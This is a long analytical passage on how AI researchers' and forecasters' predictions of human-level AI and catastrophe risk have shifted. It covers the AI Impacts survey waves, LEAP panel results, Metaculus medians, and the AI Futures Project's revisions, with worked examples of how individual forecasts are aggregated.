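Most later writers quote 2040, the date for all four groups combined. It matches the second group's answer, and that group supplied 42% of the replies. The most cited authors gave 2050, and their estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome was a third of the second group's.

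By January 2015 AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. Treating the results of such surveys as a trend would be misleading, because both the respondents and the definitions changed from one survey to the next. The gap between Müller and Bostrom's estimate of 2040 and AI Impacts' 2016 estimate of 2061 does not show that experts had grown more sceptical, because AI Impacts' definition covers every task and so sets a much higher bar. Both definitions are called HLMI, which makes them easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues' review of AI forecasting, for example, attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' results from 2023.

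### Four waves with the same questions

AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues in 2023 and 2024. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and of full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
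|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts published the results of the latest wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered almost two years ago, before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and before any of the 2026 milestones.

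Some accounts give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 wave. AI Impacts first reported 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, its paper on the 2023 wave, attributes the difference to small changes in the code and data cleaning.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form of the question, in which they estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-years form, in which they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person sees the same form throughout the survey.

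Either form yields three points on a person's forecast. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, from a family called gamma distributions. Such a curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, and it can stretch far into the future. The group then averages everyone's curves, year by year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI will be feasible within t years, and there are n respondents, the group's curve is:

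G(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the point where G(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents. Emma gives a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 46. This gamma curve passes very close to all three points:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/11.9) × e^(−t/11.9)

Dev's curve has the same shape but reaches 50% after 10 years, and Frank's reaches 50% after 100.

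| | Within 10 years | Within 22 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| Emma | 21% | 55% | 92% |
| Frank | 1% | 5% | 21% |
| Group average | 24% | 50% | 71% |

The group's date is therefore 22 years away. This differs from both Emma's middle answer of 20 years and the average of the three people's 50% dates, which is 43 years.

Some people's revisions move the group's date more than others'. If Frank halves his estimate from 100 years to 50, the group's date moves from 22 years to 20. If Emma instead shortens hers from 20 years to 15, the group's date moves from 22 years to 19. Emma's revision has the larger effect because her curve is rising steeply around the group's date, while Frank's is still nearly flat there. A published shift can therefore reflect a small revision by people in the middle or a very large one by sceptics.

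Another analyst could reasonably make different choices in this calculation. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski advises giving two points from the forecast instead of the median year alone, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, he found that respondents thought there was a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

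The form of the question also affects the answers. If Emma's view is consistent, she would answer the fixed-years form with 21%, 50% and 92%, and AI Impacts would draw the same curve for her. Real respondents, as a group, are less consistent. In 2023, those given the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had seen this in its earlier surveys too. The effect may occur because the years offered in the fixed-years form make a distant date look more reasonable. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

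### Six quiet years and a sudden move

From 2016 to 2022, the expected date of HLMI moved by only one year, despite much progress in AI. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with an accuracy that surprised biologists.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the same result as a timeline about eight years shorter, since HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in the figures first published for 2022. Both descriptions are correct. The forecast date stayed about the same, as it would if progress had been roughly what researchers expected. If they had still forecast HLMI to be 45 years away in 2022, the date would have moved to 2067.

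The standstill is less certain than the figures suggest. The early samples were small and answers varied enormously, so a real shift of several years in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The FAOL date moved 26 years later over the same period. The safest conclusion is that the two early waves show no clear change in either direction.

The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, an interval that AI Impacts puts at fourteen months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that interval. The date moved another five years earlier over the next fourteen months, bringing the total shift since 2016 to 19 years.

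Changes in method do not seem to explain the move to earlier dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the wider invitation list had no notable effect on opinion. The two forms of the question had equal weight in the 2023 estimate. Even respondents given the fixed-years form, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

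Expectations about narrower tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 such tasks in common. The expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year. Part of the reason is that these tasks were already close. If researchers expect a task in ten years, and a year later move its date one year earlier, the task is then eight years away, a fifth less than before. HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, about a third less. AI Impacts also kept every task from the 2016 list, even those AI had arguably already done, and dates close to the present can hardly move earlier.

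The tasks that respondents still considered distant in 2023 were mostly research or skilled physical work. They gave a 50% chance that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics within 27. They expected machines to be able to code an entire payment-processing website, or produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, by 2028. The estimate for the open problem is three years later than the 24 years they gave for HLMI. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because machines could outdo human mathematicians at every task without solving a particular open problem, but few respondents can have considered both dates together.

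### Views of extreme outcomes

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but their estimates of catastrophe barely rose on one question and fell on another. The average probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. Another question put the long-run effects of HLMI on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The average probability of the worst category fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If the public alarm raised by the open letters of 2023 had driven researchers' answers, their estimates of catastrophe should have risen along with their expectations of early arrival.

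This pattern fits researchers reacting to new capabilities better than it fits a general rise in worry. It isn't conclusive, because the same news coverage also carried the message that powerful AI was close.

Portfolio reports that in the next wave, in December 2024, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the average was 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and an average of 18%.

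The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The median can be 5% if 49% of people answer 10% or more, but it is at least 10% if 51% do. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across all three wordings combined. The average answer to the general question, which cannot jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points.

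Other opinions about AI's effects barely changed. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% in 2024. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 70% to 72%. Respondents also remained divided on how fast AI should develop over the next five years. In 2024, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current speed. The share who chose much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

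Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers as a group came to expect HLMI sooner, but their predictions of how soon technological progress would speed up afterward hardly changed. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for a speed-up within 30 years was 80% each time.

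### One event, two dates

In the 2023 survey, the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of people. The gap is larger than any change the surveys have found over time, and it exceeded 50 years in all four waves.

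AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the two dates differ so much, but suggests several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. Some may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have estimated when machines would be adopted, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

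Just before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and picturing it may also have pushed their dates later. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), so many AI researchers had apparently just pictured a job much like their own. AI Impacts could test this explanation by leaving out the occupation questions for a random half of the respondents.

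Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind, since someone who did would give much the same answer whichever name the survey used. Zaller, the theorist of elite cues, also argued that people often answer survey questions from whatever considerations happen to come to mind. Before taking the survey, an AI researcher who works on image models may never have needed to estimate when all labour would be automated.

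Researchers also seem unsure what their colleagues think. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", even though individual forecasts varied very widely.

Unsettled opinions can still move in a consistent direction. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93, a drop of about 35% in both cases. Between 2023 and 2024, the two waits fell by 25% and 20%. Respondents gave very different dates for HLMI and FAOL but shortened both waits by similar proportions. They may have shared a sense that AI was advancing faster than expected, without agreeing on when either milestone would arrive. The surveys are better evidence of that shift in expectations than of any particular arrival date.

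### Objections and replies

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, answers the main criticisms of the series. Her strongest replies are to the claim that people worried about AI catastrophe answered the survey and others ignored it.

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Grace says this is normal for a large survey of specialists, and that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the final page, and the typical question lost only 4% of the people who saw it, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not put many people off. AI Impacts showed each question to a random part of the sample, but critics who noticed that only a few hundred people had answered a given question often assumed that the rest had refused.

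She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who campaign about AI risk are very unlikely to be in this group, so they cannot be the reason for the 5% median.

This answers the accusation of bias well, but if people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, the figure may reflect a conventional small number more than a considered judgement. Grace's comparison also concerns risk, so it provides little evidence about whether people who expect early HLMI were more willing to respond.

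The effect of non-response was modest where AI Impacts could measure it. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so a representative sample might have produced a slightly earlier date and a higher risk.

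Response bias distorts comparisons between waves less if it stays constant. If enthusiasts were always twice as likely to reply, every wave would lean the same way and the waves could still be compared. But the response rate has fallen in every wave, from 21% to 10%, so the bias may have changed too. The rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, which makes the change in forecasts between those years less certain than the larger change before it. The surveys also cannot show how forecasts have changed inside the leading AI companies, whose staff they probably under-represent.

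Some critics doubt that respondents who answer "5%" mean it literally. In a 2023 study of forecasts of existential risk, Ezra Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times smaller than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance tiny would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%. She adds that if reflection corrected the error, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower numbers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. Her reply makes it unlikely that most respondents meant one in a million, but it does not show that they could tell 5% from 2%.

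It is also unclear what the respondents feared. Grace concedes that the question's wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and that some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction. Headlines that report their answers as the chance of human extinction therefore go beyond what they said. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer.

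The hardest objection to answer is that AI researchers have no record of forecasting such things well. AI Impacts agrees that they are experts in AI and not in prediction, and it cites research in which specialists in other fields forecast poorly. Because respondents disagree so widely, most of them must also be far wrong. Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it, and that policy has to rest on somebody's guess about the future. Those are reasons to ask researchers what they think, but they don't justify planning around 2047, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

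### Who changed their minds

The four waves cannot show how many researchers changed their minds. The 2023 sample was almost four times the size of the one before it, so even if all 738 people from 2022 had answered again, 73% of the respondents would have been new. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so about half had probably not been working in it when AI Impacts ran its first survey.

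Newcomers could therefore account for much of the difference between 2016 and 2023. In the example with Dev, Emma and Frank, adding a fourth respondent who shared Dev's view would shorten the group's forecast from 22 years to 17 without anyone changing their mind. The 13-year move between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain this way, because a field gains a limited number of members in fourteen months, and the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI far earlier than existing members did. Most of that move more likely came from researchers changing their minds, but the published averages do not establish this.

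The averages are even less informative about causes. Three researchers could each shorten their forecasts by ten years, one after trying GPT-4 on her own problems, one in deference to a famous colleague and one after reading about ChatGPT in the newspaper, and their answers would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires surveying the same people again, as one team did in 2019 with researchers from the 2016 survey and as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does now.

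## Studies that question the same people more than once

As far as they knew, Baobao Zhang and colleagues were the first to ask a group of AI researchers for the same forecast twice. In autumn 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 84 replied and 49 had given usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence both times. Since 2025 a larger panel study has surveyed experts every month, and some forecasters now publish their revisions as they make them.

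### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

The year by which the 49 researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. The change depended heavily on whether they got the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities form of the question.

| What respondents estimated | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years (average) | 22 | 9% | 5% |
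| Chance of HLMI within 20 years (average) | 22 | 21% | 11% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years (average) | 22 | 42% | 25% |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 27 | 47 | 40 |

The 22 people who estimated chances became much more doubtful. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, so their percentages should have risen slightly if their opinions had stayed the same. The 27 who estimated years barely changed, with a median answer slightly sooner than before. The change was statistically significant in the first group (p = 0.03) but not in the second (p = 0.86). For all 49 together, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. The results show no sign that these researchers came to expect HLMI sooner over the three years, and some may have come to expect it later.

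The same paper reports that researchers in 2019 expected AI to do many individual tasks sooner than researchers in 2016 had. The dates for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, and the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. These earlier dates came from a separate sample of new respondents, so they don't show that the same people moved general AI later and individual tasks earlier. Among those who answered twice, task dates moved later in the one form of the question that the team could test.

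A change in the question's wording complicates both results. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a task would be feasible, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would achieve it and make the result public. The 2019 standard is harder to meet because a laboratory may never attempt something it could do. This may be why the returning respondents gave later dates. The new respondents gave earlier dates despite the harder standard, so their optimism is probably real.

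One person could still hold both views without contradiction, because a machine could write a bestseller without outperforming people at everything. Among the new respondents, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable link between the date a person gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the dates they gave for tasks.

Three-quarters of the original respondents did not answer again. Researchers with a first degree from Asia made up 29% of that group but 14% of those who did answer again. In these surveys, they tend to expect HLMI earlier than others do, so their absence probably made both dates, 2062 and 2076, later than the full group's would have been. It cannot by itself explain the change between the dates, because both come from the same 49 people. Drop-out would distort the change only if those who left had revised their views differently from those who stayed, for example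 if the researchers most excited by recent progress were too busy to answer again.

The average opinion about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed. Among the 68 people who answered the question both times, the average was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a much more frequent survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs it and plans to continue for three years. Each monthly wave has its own theme, such as science, robotics or the economy. Panelists give probabilities or numerical estimates and can explain them in writing.

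LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it cannot correct for these volunteers being more interested in AI than many other Americans.

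Most LEAP questions have been asked only once so far, so they can't show how panelists' views have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat. In mid-2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

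Each panelist divides 100% among the levels, and the institute calculates the resulting average level. If someone moves 20 percentage points from level 8 to level 9, their average rises by 0.20.

| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

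The expert and superforecaster figures come from the 264 people in those groups who answered both times, so newcomers cannot have caused the rise. Individuals changed their forecasts more than the averages suggest. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

The institute also reports which level each person thought most likely. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. This can happen with an overall change of only 0.20 of a level, because a small revision can change a person's top choice. For example, someone who gave level 7 a 34% chance and level 8 a 33% chance would change their top choice by moving one percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

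The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters may have reacted to new AI models, or read the experts' forecasts, which the institute publishes, and given them some weight. Members of the public also answered questions about AI every month, and their average barely moved, which helps to rule out the possibility that answering the questions in itself made people take the subject more seriously.

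Two answers per person are too few to show whether the revisions will last. Some panelists also dropped out. Wave 2 had 335 experts and superforecasters, so if the first wave was about as large, roughly a fifth of the panelists did not answer the repeated question.

In the same wave, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the first time. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

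The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the date to compare with other surveys' is later. For someone who gave all of these median answers, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

### The reasons panelists give

Panelists can interpret the same event in opposite ways. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The AI company Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from general release. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as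 evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the fourth wave, found deep disagreements among panelists who gave similar forecasts. Some thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others thought that AI agents would let companies greatly increase their revenue without hiring more people. A fall in share prices might therefore lead the first group, but not the second, to revise its forecasts.

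These explanations are about why someone holds a forecast now. To learn why a forecast changed, the institute would need to compare what the same person wrote in the first and second rounds. Even that would be incomplete evidence, since people can give a sensible reason for a new opinion without knowing what led them to it.

The ninth wave also asked panelists what they would expect if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. The median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective protection first.

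Forecasts of this kind record in advance how people think they should respond to news. If progress turns out to be rapid, LEAP can check whether the same panelists raise their estimates towards 10%. A panelist who stayed at 2% would either have changed their mind about what rapid progress implies or have failed to follow their own reasoning.

### The dispute over "slow", "moderate" and "rapid"

These slow and rapid scenarios came from LEAP's first wave, and they had already drawn criticism. The original question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher.

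Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey's "slow" scenario was already an extremely ambitious forecast and that respondents could not choose less progress. Anyone who expected AI to stall would have to pick "slow" and would appear to predict considerable advances. Calling this scenario slow might also lead respondents to think of great progress as normal.

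One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered any lower level of progress. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the "slow" level. This answers the complaint that pessimists had no scenario to choose, but the labels may still have influenced panelists' choices. Testing that would require giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

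Bouchard's second objection led to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, so the 23% was a forecast of the share who would choose rapid progress.

Suppose Hana is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. Omar thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Hana answers 23%. Omar may well give the same answer, since 23% is the weighted average of his two cases, even though he sees a 23% chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" and Hana sees no chance of that.

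By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its report, after a blogger who writes as titotal convinced it that this was an error. The updated version of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* also describes the result as an expected share of panelists. The institute asked about a vote because it can count the votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasters, whereas nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid".

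The mistake matters more for readers who want the probability of rapid progress than for those studying changes of opinion. If LEAP repeats the question word for word and the expected share rises from 23% to 35%, panelists will have changed their views, though perhaps of their colleagues rather than of AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made a similar complaint about the fifth wave, saying that the institute's summary lost the nuance of its full report. Good Judgment had an interest in the matter, because it sells superforecasters' predictions and the summary concerned when AI would beat superforecasters.

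### Short-term forecasts compared with outcomes

Long-range forecasts will take decades to check, but some of the same panelists have made forecasts that were tested within weeks. One was about the 80% time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the time a human expert needs for the longest software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The best result was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

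On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result had already reached the public's median forecast for December and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left.

The experts' figure implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But when asked for the year a model would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to the extrapolation. Experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, but more probably many of them answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

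A forecast from the fourth wave was further off. In November and December 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

However, a reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The previous four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. AI systems as a group had therefore advanced from three solved problems to five, not from one to five. The problems also change every few months. Experts did underestimate the score, but this is weak evidence that they were four years behind actual progress.

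Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey that AI Digest ran around the time OpenAI announced o3. The median respondent predicted a score of 40% on the FrontierMath mathematics test by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, respondents predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their prediction was 20 points too low.

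Researchers have sometimes expected too much progress from AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers' 2016 forecasts together implied that AI would achieve about four of the tasks on the survey's list by January 2022, but it had achieved only two. One was beating top poker players, which happened two years before the median forecast date. The other was beating professional testers at a set of Atari games, which researchers had expected around 2033 and a program achieved by March 2020. The true number may be higher, because nobody had tried recent language models on several of the other tasks.

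Forecasters underestimate scores on well-known tests more often than they underestimate progress on tasks that nobody is attempting, possibly because companies compete to raise those scores. A panelist who sees a forecast of a test score turn out wrong should therefore revise their forecast for the next test more than their forecast for AGI.

### Metaculus and its moving median

Surveys record opinion on a few dates, while the forecasting website Metaculus records it continuously, because anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its best-known question on AGI, open since 2020, asks when someone will announce a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, assemble a complicated model car, do well in a wide range of academic subjects and solve programming problems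 of the kind set in job interviews.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote that the average Metaculus estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from 50 years to five over four years. Some of that fall came in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, when Google and DeepMind published several stronger models. Someone comparing only a 2021 survey with a 2023 repeat could easily have credited the whole change to ChatGPT.

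The median has also moved later, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 a year later. Most of that shift came in the second half of 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. One possible reason is that OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Another is that an Olympiad medal does nothing to meet the requirement for a robot that can assemble a model car. The median alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

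Part of any shift to a later date may not reflect a change of mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in each year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that it is still absent after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to 50% after 6.6 years. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster's yearly estimate is still 10%, the median is again 6.6 years away, so the predicted date has moved one year later. Under this assumption, the passing of the year explains about half of the two-year delay during 2025.

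Good reasoning should also produce a record in which forecasts sometimes move earlier and sometimes later. Someone who has already taken account of all the evidence cannot know which way the next piece will change their forecast. A forecaster who revises in the same direction month after month has probably been reacting too slowly.

The daily record is useful for studying causes, because a sharp move within two days of an announcement has far fewer rival explanations than a change between surveys a year apart. But Metaculus is not a panel, because its users come and go. A famous result may attract visitors who already expected AGI soon, which would move the median earlier even if no regular user changed their forecast. Researchers with access to individual histories could separate the effect of new users from that of existing users changing their minds. But they would still be studying people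 who enjoy forecasting and chose this question, and such people are a poor sample of AI experts or of the public.

### The AI Futures authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes individual forecasts under each forecaster's name, with the reasons for each change. It is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. The scenario's lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median AGI forecast of 2028 at the time. By the end of 2025 he had moved it to about 2030. A main reason for the group's later dates was a new forecasting model in which AI assistance speeds up research less before coding is fully automated.

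Several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction of AGI in 2027. The authors replied that they had never been confident of that year. It had been their single most likely year, which is different from their median, the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and spreads the rest over the following two decades, their median could be 2032. Comparing an old most likely year with a new median makes a revision look larger than it was.

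The group's revision in summer 2026 moved its dates slightly earlier. The authors forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously estimated its arrival from METR's time horizons, but it was unclear how long a horizon it would need. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is:

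t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would take about 15 months. Readers can see how much each reason contributes to a revision, which they can't do with a survey answer.

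Kokotajlo based his estimate of the doubling time on both survey evidence and the opinions of colleagues. In surveys, Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for one unusually strong model raised that to about 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly out of deference to researchers he respects, who had the impression that progress was slower.

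He also compared events with the 2025 scenario and judged that AI was advancing at about 75% of the speed it described. His co-authors trusted the model less. Eli Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and observed that a similar adjustment to an earlier model now looked right. Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

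The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting. Their new dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, whereas previously they had not decided whether to allow for such delays. Ruling out delays makes a date earlier even if the forecaster's opinion of the technology has not changed, so the 2026 dates are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

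The record covers only three authors, all of whom have staked their reputations on this subject, so it cannot represent expert opinion in general. The reasons they gave may also be less independent of their conclusions than the formula suggests. They acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to avoid this by setting the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his estimates for uplift.

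## Experiments that try to change opinions about AI

Surveys show that opinions have changed, but researchers must infer the cause. In an experiment, they present evidence or an argument and measure how opinions change. Experiments give the strongest evidence about the cause when researchers randomly choose who receives the treatment, because the untreated group shows how opinions would have changed without it. The two best-known attempts to change the minds of forecasters and AI specialists had no untreated group, so they are better evidence of how much opinions changed than of why.

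### The persuasion tournament

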